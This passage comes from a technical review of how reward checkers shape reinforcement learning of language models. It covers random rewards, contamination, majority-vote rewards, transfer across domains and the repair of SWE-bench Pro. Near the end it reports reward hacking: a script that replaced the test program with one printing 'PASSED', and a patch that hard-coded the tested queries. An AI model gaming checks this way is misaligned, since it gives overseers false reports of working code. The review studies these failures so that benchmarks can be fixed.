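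Shao and colleagues also rewarded any response that contained the word "python", and the Qwen2.5-Math models improved. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the same reward caused a collapse. Their idea of conditional advantage explains the difference, because rewarding a habit helps if the responses that show it tend to be correct.

The evidence that clipping is responsible is weaker. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, coin-toss rewards no longer gave a reliable gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the opposite result from a similar comparison with the same model, in which runs without clipping often improved and runs with clipping sometimes declined. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. Without clipping, the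 policy's responses also became more varied, so the gains didn't require the policy to concentrate on a few habits. Both teams saw large differences between runs that differed only in random seed, so a handful of runs could appear to support either conclusion.

### Did the model already know the answers?

A model's training data is contaminated if it includes the problems later used to test the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for contamination by giving models only the first 60% of each problem.

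| Model and test | Rest of the problem reproduced word for word | Correct answer given anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The team used a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5. The results are strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen much of MATH-500. If so, a random reward might only make the model better at recalling and presenting answers it had memorized.

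To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and squares, and trained the model on 700 of them at a time. Rewarding correct answers gave steady progress. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems and almost none on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined the model's performance.

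Wu and colleagues conclude that the original gains came from contamination rather than mathematical ability. However, the new problems were also very hard for the model. Their answers were long decimals, which the model almost never matched exactly, so the team had to give partial credit for near misses. If a model needs some initial skill to benefit from random rewards, it would not improve on these problems either, so the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

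*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of memorization inside the model. The team measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. When they rewarded wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell during training, while its perplexity on the questions and answers together rose. In Llama-3.1-8B, both rose. They also found that they could strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling the activity of certain middle-layer neurons up or down.

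This shows where in the network the change happens, but it is less conclusive about memorization. Yan and colleagues counted every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterward as leaked, which would include questions that improved because of better formatting. On LiveMathBench, scores rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute that gain to formatting and existing ability rather than recall.

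### Do strong models suffer less from bad rewards?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that already do well on the training problems. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained on R1's responses, started at 65.6% on MATH-500 and reached 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping. It also improved with clipping, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model, did not make similar gains.

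Their explanation compares a coin toss with a perfect checker. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts are correct. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, a perfect checker gives each correct rollout an advantage of 0.25, for a total of 3. With coin tosses, the expected loss from this total is

number correct × number wrong / group size = 12 × 4 / 16 = 3

The loss is largest when half of the rollouts are correct, and it shrinks as the policy improves beyond that point. Chen and colleagues also prove that when most rollouts are correct, rejected correct answers account for more of the loss than accepted wrong ones.

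The calculation explains why scores fluctuate less in strong models, but not why those scores rise. The expected loss equals the whole advantage a perfect checker would give, so on average correct responses are not favored. The formula also gives the same loss for 4 correct rollouts as for 12.

These experiments also don't rule out contamination. Chen and colleagues note that both the Llama model underlying R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the model it was distilled from show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The smaller Qwen model's failure to improve suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce a gain, but it may still be necessary.

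### Random rewards on new problems

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided contamination by generating new arithmetic word problems. They used OLMo-2 7B, whose developers released copies from many points in its training. They compared a copy from the end of pretraining, which uses mostly web text, with one from slightly later, after training on selected, higher-quality data had begun.

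Both copies learned from exactly the same responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

| Source of the responses | Average gain of the earlier copy (initially 2.5%) | Average gain of the later copy (initially 13.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later copy | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later copy gained more from identical data, so the accuracy of the responses can't be the whole explanation. Memorized answers can't be the whole explanation either, because the problems were new. What the model had learned before reinforcement learning must matter in some other way.

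In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run got above 23%. Perhaps the instruction prompted useful habits that some sequences of random updates happened to strengthen. Mao and colleagues say the model may simply have learned to choose words in a way that produces correct answers more reliably.

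The best runs make random rewards look more effective than they are, since identifying the best run requires checking its answers. Across 12 copies from the later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points. This may also explain why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit with the finished OLMo2 model.

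None of the three explanations accounts for all the results. Contamination fits Qwen2.5-Math's unusually large gains on older tests, and existing habits could explain gains on new problems. Clipping might help strengthen those habits, but the two experiments that removed it had conflicting results. Gupta and Joshi also consider the mechanism unresolved.

### Does training add solutions or only make them more likely?

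A related challenge is that the verdicts matter, but RLVR only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves one 30% of the time and the other 2%. After training, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and never solves the harder one.

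| Average over the two problems | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 64% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Training nearly triples the score for one attempt but halves it for 256 attempts. GRPO could cause this drop because 85% of groups of eight attempts would contain no correct solution to the harder problem. The policy would rarely receive a reward for that problem, while updates from other problems could make correct solutions to it even less likely.

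In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that current RLVR methods do not produce fundamentally new ways of reasoning and that the original model's abilities still limit the trained one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarizes their results as showing that RLVR often improves the first attempt but leaves pass@k at large k unchanged or lower.

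One objection is that when k is large, a model can get a problem right by luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also valid would remove such successes, and might show that the original model could solve fewer problems than its pass@k suggests.

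The same pattern appears in programming, where luck is less of a problem because a random guess almost never passes the tests. Xu, He and colleagues compared GRPO with NOPO on CodeContests. GRPO raised the score with one attempt per problem but lowered it with 512, while NOPO raised both. Both methods learned from the same kind of verdict, so the drop at 512 attempts came from how GRPO used the verdicts.

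The quality of the verdicts also matters. According to Gupta and Joshi, when Zhu and Kang trained a model on answer keys that repeated its own mistakes, its pass@k fell below the original model's for every k above 1.

Another reply, associated with the ProRL project, is that most experiments are too short and that longer training can take a policy beyond the original model. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic runs give some evidence that training can go beyond the original model. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average reward rose above the original model's best-of-16 reward, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's did not. However, 16 attempts are too few to show that the original model could never have done as well.

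The clearest evidence of a new ability would be success on a problem that the original model fails in all of many attempts. Ordinary RLVR provides little training signal on such problems because no rollout earns a reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* gives this as the reason training tends to stay within what the original model could already do, and argues that a curriculum can extend that range. A curriculum orders the training problems so that easier ones prepare the policy for harder ones. The checker can then reward solutions that the original model almost never produced, but only after training on easier problems has made them likely enough to sample.

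Even if RLVR only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, the checker still contributes by selecting the correct ones. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is correct.

### Rewards without an answer key

Some methods use no reference answer and compute the reward from the policy's own answers. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) samples many responses to each question from the policy, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards the responses that match it.

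Suppose the correct answer is 12 and eight rollouts give 7, 7, 3, 5, 9, 12, 15 and 20. The majority answer is 7, so two wrong responses earn a reward and the only correct one does not. The other five responses are wrong and earn no reward, so five of the eight verdicts are right. A wrong majority can therefore produce mostly correct verdicts. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one TTRL run, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

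That 92% makes the signal look better than it is. In the example, five of the eight verdicts are right, but GRPO reinforces only the two responses that gave 7.

TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2% by training it on the test questions without their answers. Contamination may have helped, since the model could complete 20% of those problems word for word when given the first 60% of each. Shao and colleagues tried TTRL on ten models and found that it worked consistently for the Qwen family but often failed for other models.

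Longer runs can collapse, which is a more serious problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al., 2026), as described by Gupta and Joshi, covers several rewards that a model derives from its own outputs. All of them strengthened the model's initial preferences and eventually led to collapse, by about step 1,000 even in the most stable settings. In one run with majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

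Collapse happens because training makes the most common answer more common, even when it is wrong, and so more likely to win the next vote. The policy can eventually earn the full reward by always giving the same wrong answer. Average scores may hide the early damage. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, although their accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose.

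A little outside checking prevents much of this. JURY-RL, which Gupta and Joshi also describe, takes the majority answer and tries to prove in Lean that it is correct. The vote counts as verified only if the proof succeeds. For three models, JURY-RL's average score over nine benchmarks matched that of training with real answer keys. In one case, the scores were 35.40 and 35.56.

JURY-RL still depends on translating the problem and its answer into a formal statement. The answers its pipeline accepts are correct 84.5% of the time. Lean's kernel is far more reliable than that, so many of the errors probably come from unfaithful translations, which also affect formal training problems.

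Other experiments suggest that where outside information is applied matters more than how much there is. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the developers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. A tool-based verifier also helped when it was used only to give some votes more weight, even though just 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted were correct. Discarding every answer it rejected made the results worse. Stabilizing training without outside information delays collapse but cannot correct a majority vote that is consistently wrong.

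### How much credit does the checker deserve?

A run with random rewards can serve as a control. Its score includes any gains from practice with the prompt, strengthened habits and chance. The difference in score between that run and one with correct rewards roughly measures what the verdicts contributed.

| Model and test | Gain from random rewards | Gain from correct rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
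| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 21.4 | 29.1 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 2024 AIME | 10.2 | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| OLMo-2 7B early in pretraining, new arithmetic problems | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| OLMo-2 7B at the end of pretraining, new arithmetic problems | 4.3 | 79.5 | 75.2 |

The OLMo-2 rows from Mao and colleagues show how much the checker's contribution depends on the model. Early in pretraining, the model couldn't benefit even from perfect verdicts. By the end of pretraining, it still solved only 2.5% of the problems, but training with correct verdicts raised its accuracy to about 82% on average. Random verdicts did little. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, about three quarters of the gain was available without any verdicts.

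The remaining quarter may also be a different kind of improvement. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote more and more of its solutions in code. With correct rewards, its use of code rose at first, then fell as its reasoning in ordinary language became more accurate. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from responses containing Python, the format reward no longer helped the model, but rewarding correct answers still did.

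Such controls matter because much of the evidence on checkers comes from one family of models. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. They recommend including runs with random and format rewards, training more than one model family, and testing on problems published after the models' training data ends.

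## Do gains stop where the checkers' coverage stops?

Even when a checker's verdicts cause the improvement, they cover only some tasks and some properties of a response. This could limit which problems enter training, which properties earn a reward, and which skills carry over to tasks that no checker grades. The last limit matters most, because gaps in the training problems would do little harm if skills learned on checkable problems carried over to everything else.

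### Cutting problems to fit the checker

In *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) started with 643,374 math problems from public collections to build a training set for reinforcement learning. They kept only problems with a single answer that is hard to guess and can be written as a number or formula. They also removed duplicates, which left 204,112 of the original problems. The table gives the main kinds of unsuitable problem. Some problems matched several filters.

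| Kind of problem | Number flagged | Why the team removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 117,018 | A model can guess the right option without valid reasoning |
| Several parts | 87,984 | How to reward partly correct answers is an open question |
| Proof | 40,509 | Correct proofs vary, and there is no quick way to check one written in ordinary language |
| Yes or no | 5,375 | A model can guess |

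Three quarters of the proof problems came from one collection of olympiad problems. An answer matcher can't grade proofs, so using one shifts training away from proving and toward calculating. A proof kernel could grade the excluded problems, but only after someone had translated them into formal statements.

The team recovered some of the multiple-choice problems by having a large language model rewrite them. For example, a question that offered four possible lengths would become a request to calculate the length. After further checks, the team added 47,010 rewritten problems to the collection, bringing the total to 251,122.

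*DAPO* describes changing the problems so that every answer is an integer, which is easy to parse. If the original answer has the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrites the question to ask for a + b + c. The resulting training set has 17,000 problems.

This avoids most of the notation that answer matchers mishandle, but it can create new errors. Suppose the correct answer is (3 + √5)/2, so the stored integer is 3 + 5 + 2 = 10. A policy that wrongly arrives at (5 + √3)/2 would also output 10 and be rewarded. Unless the question asks for the simplest form, a policy could also write the correct answer as (6 + √20)/4, output 30 and get no reward.

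Developers also drop problems that current models can't solve. For most of its sources, Big-Math kept a problem only if either of two Llama models had matched the stored answer at least once. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, applied a similar rule to GURU, a six-domain training collection. They removed any problem that a strong model failed in all 16 attempts, because such failures often point to an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. The rule also removes valid problems that are too hard for the model, and models may have the most to learn from those.

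GURU shrank from 684,900 problems to 91,900, partly because the team also removed duplicates and easy problems. Science shrank the most, from 232,000 problems to 3,600, and went from a third of the raw problems to only 4% of the final collection. Cheng and colleagues filtered science more strictly because its data and its model judge were less reliable.

Rules can check less of ordinary schoolwork than the standard math collections suggest. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 60.3% of the real math exam questions it examined had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. Across many college subjects, the share was 45.4%.

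### Qualities that earn no reward

Even on a checkable task, the checker may not test everything that matters. A patch can pass every test and be too messy for a maintainer to merge, a valid Lean proof can prove the wrong theorem, and a one-word story can satisfy a limit on repeated words.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the effect of the training prompts from the effect of the reward. They used the same algorithm to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no training beyond pretraining, on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition math problems, web questions from several subjects, or requests from ordinary conversation. The reward came from either a verifier that compared the final answer with a stored one or a reward model that scored the whole response without using a stored answer.

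| Training prompts | Source of the reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Math | Rule checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Model judge with stored answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

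All the combinations did about equally well on mathematics and code, but on conversation the best score was twice the worst. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on the math prompts and 12.7 on the web questions, probably because answers to the web questions can differ in more than the final result.

More checkable data doesn't seem to close the gap. Another team trained General-Reasoner-4B with the same judge on 46 times as many web questions, and it scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. The gap also appeared in an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 35.6 after training on math with the checker and 63.6 after training on conversation.

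The size of the gap depends on the judge, however. It was 31 points when Yin and colleagues graded AlpacaEval 2 with Qwen2-72B-Instruct, but 13 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash, under which the conversation-trained policy scored 21.9 and the math-trained one 8.9. The reward model may also share some preferences with both judges, which would raise the scores of policies trained with it.

Training with the math checker, which graded only boxed answers, raised the conversation score from 4.3 to 29.9, so the gain extended well beyond what the checker measured. Some of this gain may come from the model learning to answer a request at all, which pretraining doesn't teach directly.

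### Does training on checked problems help elsewhere?

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested transfer from mathematics more broadly. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on math problems alone, rewarding correct answers, and fine-tuned another to imitate a larger model's correct solutions to the same problems. Each score in the table is an average over four tests.

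| Tests | Before training | Reinforcement learning on math | Imitation of math solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as code and science | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Other tasks, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The figure of 51.0 is the mean of the four scores in the paper, which gives the average as 60.0.)

Reinforcement learning on math improved the other groups of tasks too, while imitation made the model much worse at tasks that need little reasoning. The team also compared more than 20 released models, and those trained by reinforcement learning consistently kept or improved more of their other abilities.

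The average for other reasoning overstates the transfer, because the score on one planning test, ACPBench, rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The imitation-trained copy reached 68.6 on that test, so the original model may have scored low only because it didn't answer in the expected form. On the remaining three tests, reinforcement learning added 9.5 points on average, compared with 26.1 in mathematics. The score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, rose only from 69.2 to 70.0.

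Transfer into mathematics seems easier than transfer out of it. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time and tested it on all four. The logic problems require working out who is lying and who is telling the truth, and the puzzles cover 36 types of task.

| Trained on | Gain in math | Gain in science | Gain in logic | Gain in puzzles |
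|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Logic problems improved math almost as much as math problems did, but math problems did little for logic or puzzles.

Formatting probably inflates the gains in math and science. The untrained model scored only about 10% on the science test, GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Training on math raised its score to 19.6%, still below chance. Yin and colleagues measured 43.4% for the same untrained model on a subset of GPQA. Yang and colleagues' grading program therefore probably failed to read many of the early answers, and training on any domain could have fixed the formatting.

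Other evidence suggests that some transfer into mathematics is real. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors on MATH-500 and found that training on conversation cut reasoning errors from 26.6% of answers to 20.0%. Only 1.8% of answers had formatting errors before this training.

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model only on puzzles that require satisfying several constraints at once. Their measure of the model's best achievable performance on hard math problems rose from 16.0% to 36.0%. The training combined imitation of puzzle solutions, which added 7 points to pass@32 on a hard math test, with reinforcement learning that gave a bonus for unusual correct solutions. The starting model had already been fine-tuned, so it may have learned the mathematics then or in pretraining.

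Cheng and colleagues found a similar split across their six domains. They trained 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on each domain separately, using 3,000 problems per domain. Scores in math, code and science rose when the models trained on other domains. Scores in logic, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) rose mainly when the models trained on that same domain. Within math and code, training on other domains raised scores much more on the easier tests than on AIME or the harder programming tests.

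The team then trained models on the whole GURU collection, which includes logic-grid puzzles. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.4% on a test of such puzzles, while three models that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics and science scored at most 1.0%. The test gives partial credit, so scores that close to zero suggest that the other models often failed to produce a readable answer. Part of the gap may therefore come from practice with the format.

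Both teams think math transfers well because the models saw so much of it in pretraining, and that logic puzzles need direct training because the models saw fewer of them. Neither team measured this, but it would fit the results with random rewards, which also depended on earlier training.

Training on a checked domain can also weaken skills outside it. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on math, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. Training in the reverse order gave 40.8% on science and preserved the model's math ability. Training on math, science and logic together gave 95.4% on logic, compared with 88.1% from logic alone. Cheng and colleagues found that training on harder math problems raised the AIME score from 15.8 to 21.7 but lowered the score on HumanEval, an easy programming test, from 82.3 to 73.1.

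Gains therefore transfer to tasks the checkers don't cover, but unevenly, as they did with the new types of instruction in IFBench. Where transfer is weak, developers need some way to reward the uncovered tasks directly.

### Rewards for questions that rules can't grade

Su and colleagues tried to widen coverage by replacing the rule-based checker with a model judge. They used 773,000 math problems from school exams and 638,000 questions from college exams on subjects such as law, medicine and economics. The reference answers in the math tests average 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, compared with about one word in GSM8K and MATH.

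The judge reads the reference answer and the last line of the response and decides whether they match. To train it, the team collected 160,000 verdicts that a 72-billion-parameter model had given during a reinforcement-learning run, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce them. The judge can also give a soft reward between 0 and 1, based on its confidence in the verdict.

The team compared this judge with a rule that accepted any response containing the reference text. Before training, the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 43.4% on the math questions and 15.0% on the college questions.

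| Number of training problems | Math, rule | Math, judge | College subjects, rule | College subjects, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2% | 63.4% | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 60,000 | 63.1% | 63.6% | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 | 51.7% | 65.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% |

Training on more college questions made the policy worse when the rule graded answers, but the policy kept improving with the judge. By 100,000 problems, the policy trained with the rule had lost most of its initial gain. The rule was unusually crude: it would reject any rewording of a long reference answer and accept a response that listed several candidates, including the right one. A better rule might not have failed in the same way.

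The 72-billion-parameter model used to train the judge also graded the final tests, so any errors the two share would bias the results in the judge's favor. This is less of a concern because GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with the larger model's. In the published version, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that the approach also worked on seven benchmarks unlike the training data.

VeriFree, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, doesn't use a separate program or judge at all. The policy writes its reasoning as usual. The training program then discards the policy's answer, puts the reference answer in its place and calculates how likely the policy was to write it:

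reward = probability of the reference answer, given the question and the policy's reasoning

Suppose the reference answer is 8/5 and, after a certain chain of reasoning, the policy has a 60% chance of writing "8/5". A checker that accepts only that exact answer would give a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6. VeriFree gives 0.6 every time, which removes the randomness of sampling an answer.

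VeriFree also trains the policy to write the reference answer, and does so more strongly when the policy is already likely to give that answer after its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that ends with a total of 7 apples when the reference answer is 6. Two earlier methods would have trained the model to write 6 after that faulty reasoning just as strongly as after sound reasoning. VeriFree would barely do so, because the policy is unlikely to answer 6 after reasoning that ends in 7.

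The equivalence does not hold when an answer has several correct forms. If the policy would write "1.6" another 30% of the time, a checker that recognized both forms would give an average of 0.9, but VeriFree would still give 0.6.

The team compared VeriFree with a model judge on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers 14 subject areas, from physics to law.

| Model | Before training | With a model judge | With VeriFree |
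|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |

VeriFree did about as well as the judge and used less memory. Some of the improvement over the original models may come from better formatting, as Lyu found on other multiple-choice tests, but that would help both methods.

VeriFree still needs a reference answer, preferably a short one. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens, which left about 61,000. A good legal argument could take thousands of forms, so the probability of one particular wording would be a poor measure of the quality of the reasoning. Su and colleagues' judge can handle longer answers, but it also needs a reference to compare them with. Both methods extend training to more subjects, but they can't grade an essay or a business plan without a reference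 answer, which is why developers have turned to rubrics, or lists of grading criteria.

### Does progress follow checkability?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei calls this verifier's law and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is easy to verify if it meets five conditions:

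- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Solutions can be ranked by how good they are. (Averaging pass-or-fail verdicts over many problems can serve the same purpose.)

People can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes a hard competition problem trivial to check, and a thorough test suite does the same for a program. This is harder to do for some tasks. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a new diet is healthy takes years.

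Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, and nearly all of them are easy to verify. But Wei also points out that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. Few such benchmarks exist for comparison, so the record can't show that AI progresses more slowly on hard-to-verify tasks.

The training experiments are a better test, and their results are mixed. In Yang and colleagues' study, a program could grade both the logic problems and the puzzles, and the model was trained equally on each. It reached 97.7% on logic but only 29.0% on the puzzles, so how fast a model learns a task doesn't depend only on whether a program can check the answers. Conversation fails Wei's first condition because people disagree about what makes a good reply. Yet in Yin and colleagues' experiment, training with a reward model raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3 to 61.2.

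On the other hand, the law correctly predicts that a verifier's weaknesses will slow training, as happened when rules recognized fewer than half of the correct science answers. The law is about how easy training is, so it doesn't imply that progress stops where checking becomes difficult. Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much better at verifiable tasks than at others.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that how easily a task can be repeated matters as much as how easily it can be checked. Patel's example is computer use, in which an AI system operates websites and applications as a person would. It is easy to check whether an order went through or a tax return was submitted, yet progress had been much slower than in coding.

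Current training methods need many attempts to learn anything. For a coding task, a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of the same project, but if a thousand agents practiced the same checkout on Amazon's real website, the company would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of popular websites and applications, but Patel says this takes a lot of labor.

Computer use alone doesn't prove that gains stop where the checkers' coverage stops. Patel acknowledges that models are also pretrained on less high-quality visual data and that video quickly fills their working memory. Patel also expects rapid progress once AI can build accurate copies of applications by itself.

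The argument is stronger for tasks that nobody can rerun. It is easy to check who won an election or whether a business made money, but the result takes months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun the election a thousand times to find out which decision won it. Wei's conditions cover the speed and scale of checking, and Patel adds that the attempt itself must be easy to repeat.

According to Patel, AI companies are betting that training on enough repeatable, checkable tasks will produce general skills that work elsewhere. Patel calls this an open question and doubts that such training will be enough by itself. One reason is a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models trained on short inputs may perform worse on long ones. If skills don't carry over from short tasks to long ones, they may not carry over from office tasks to running a company. This is weak evidence,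 and Patel admits to perhaps reading too much into the remark.

Results on paid work suggest that gains can extend beyond what checkers cover. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects. People judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's, so a high score requires qualities that no simple program can check. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

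The scores show that models can improve greatly at work that ordinary checkers can't grade. It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from training on checkable tasks, because developers don't disclose which rewards they used. Skills may have transferred from mathematics and coding, or model judges and human graders may have rewarded similar projects directly. Better pretraining could also have contributed.

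## Who writes the checkers, and can models take over?

Training models on more tasks requires more checkers. People have written most of them so far, and many never intended their work to be used to train a model.

### Where the parts come from

| Kind of checker | Who writes the program | Who supplies the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Math answer matcher | Library maintainers, such as those of Math-Verify and SymPy | Contest setters and authors of exams |
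| Tests for short programs | The team that builds the sandbox | Contest setters |
| Tests for software repairs | The team that assembles the data set | The project's own developers |
| Proof kernel | Lean's developers | Mathlib's contributors for the definitions, and people or models for each theorem |
| Instruction checker | Researchers, who write a function for each rule | Nobody, because the prompt contains the rule |

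One program can grade any number of problems, but most problems need their own reference answer or tests. Writing these references takes most of the labor, and AI developers avoid much of it by collecting ones that people wrote for other purposes. According to OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro's tasks are drawn automatically from the history of feature changes in existing projects. The projects' developers wrote the tests for their own changes, so a test may require details that the task never mentions, as with `get_annotation`.

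Making borrowed tests fair takes expert time. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that 93 professional developers screened SWE-bench tasks to produce the Verified set. OpenAI later found many unfair tests in that set. FrontierCode tasks took 40 hours each, which suggests that writing tasks from scratch takes even longer.

### What it took to repair SWE-bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how people and models shared the work of repairing a benchmark. In the main round, one language model compared each task's instruction with its tests and reference patch, while another read agents' failed attempts and judged whether the agent or the task was at fault. Together they flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. Twenty-three contracted engineers then spent 404 hours, about two per flagged task, deciding which flags were justified, and rejected the flags on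 45 tasks.

The new version repairs 391 tasks and drops 89. Most of the repairs came from a later review of the whole set, so the work probably took well over 404 hours in total.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks dropped |
|---|---|---|
| The grading setup or environment decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| The tests require something the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| The tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 |
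| The instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Engineers could usually fix a missing requirement simply by adding one sentence to the instruction. In one task, two agents followed the instruction and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The engineers added a requirement to remove the ".app" ending. To check such edits, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, wrote a solution from the new instruction alone. The edit went into the release only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

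Weak tests were harder to deal with. The engineers added one assertion but wrote no new tests, so they dropped nearly every task with weak tests, and almost all the remaining tests are still the original developers' work. In one task with weak tests, a cache passed even though it stored nothing and never found anything. Some weak tests survived, since Rajan got wrong patches past the repaired tests. One of these patches was a query converter that consisted of a table of the 16 tested queries.

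Some faults in the harness needed only one fix for the whole benchmark. The original harness graded each patch in the sandbox that the agent had just used. A script that solved nothing earned full marks by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". Grading every patch in a fresh copy of the environment prevented this for all 642 remaining tasks.

### Can models write the tests?

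A model can easily generate new inputs for a test, but it also has to get the expected result right.

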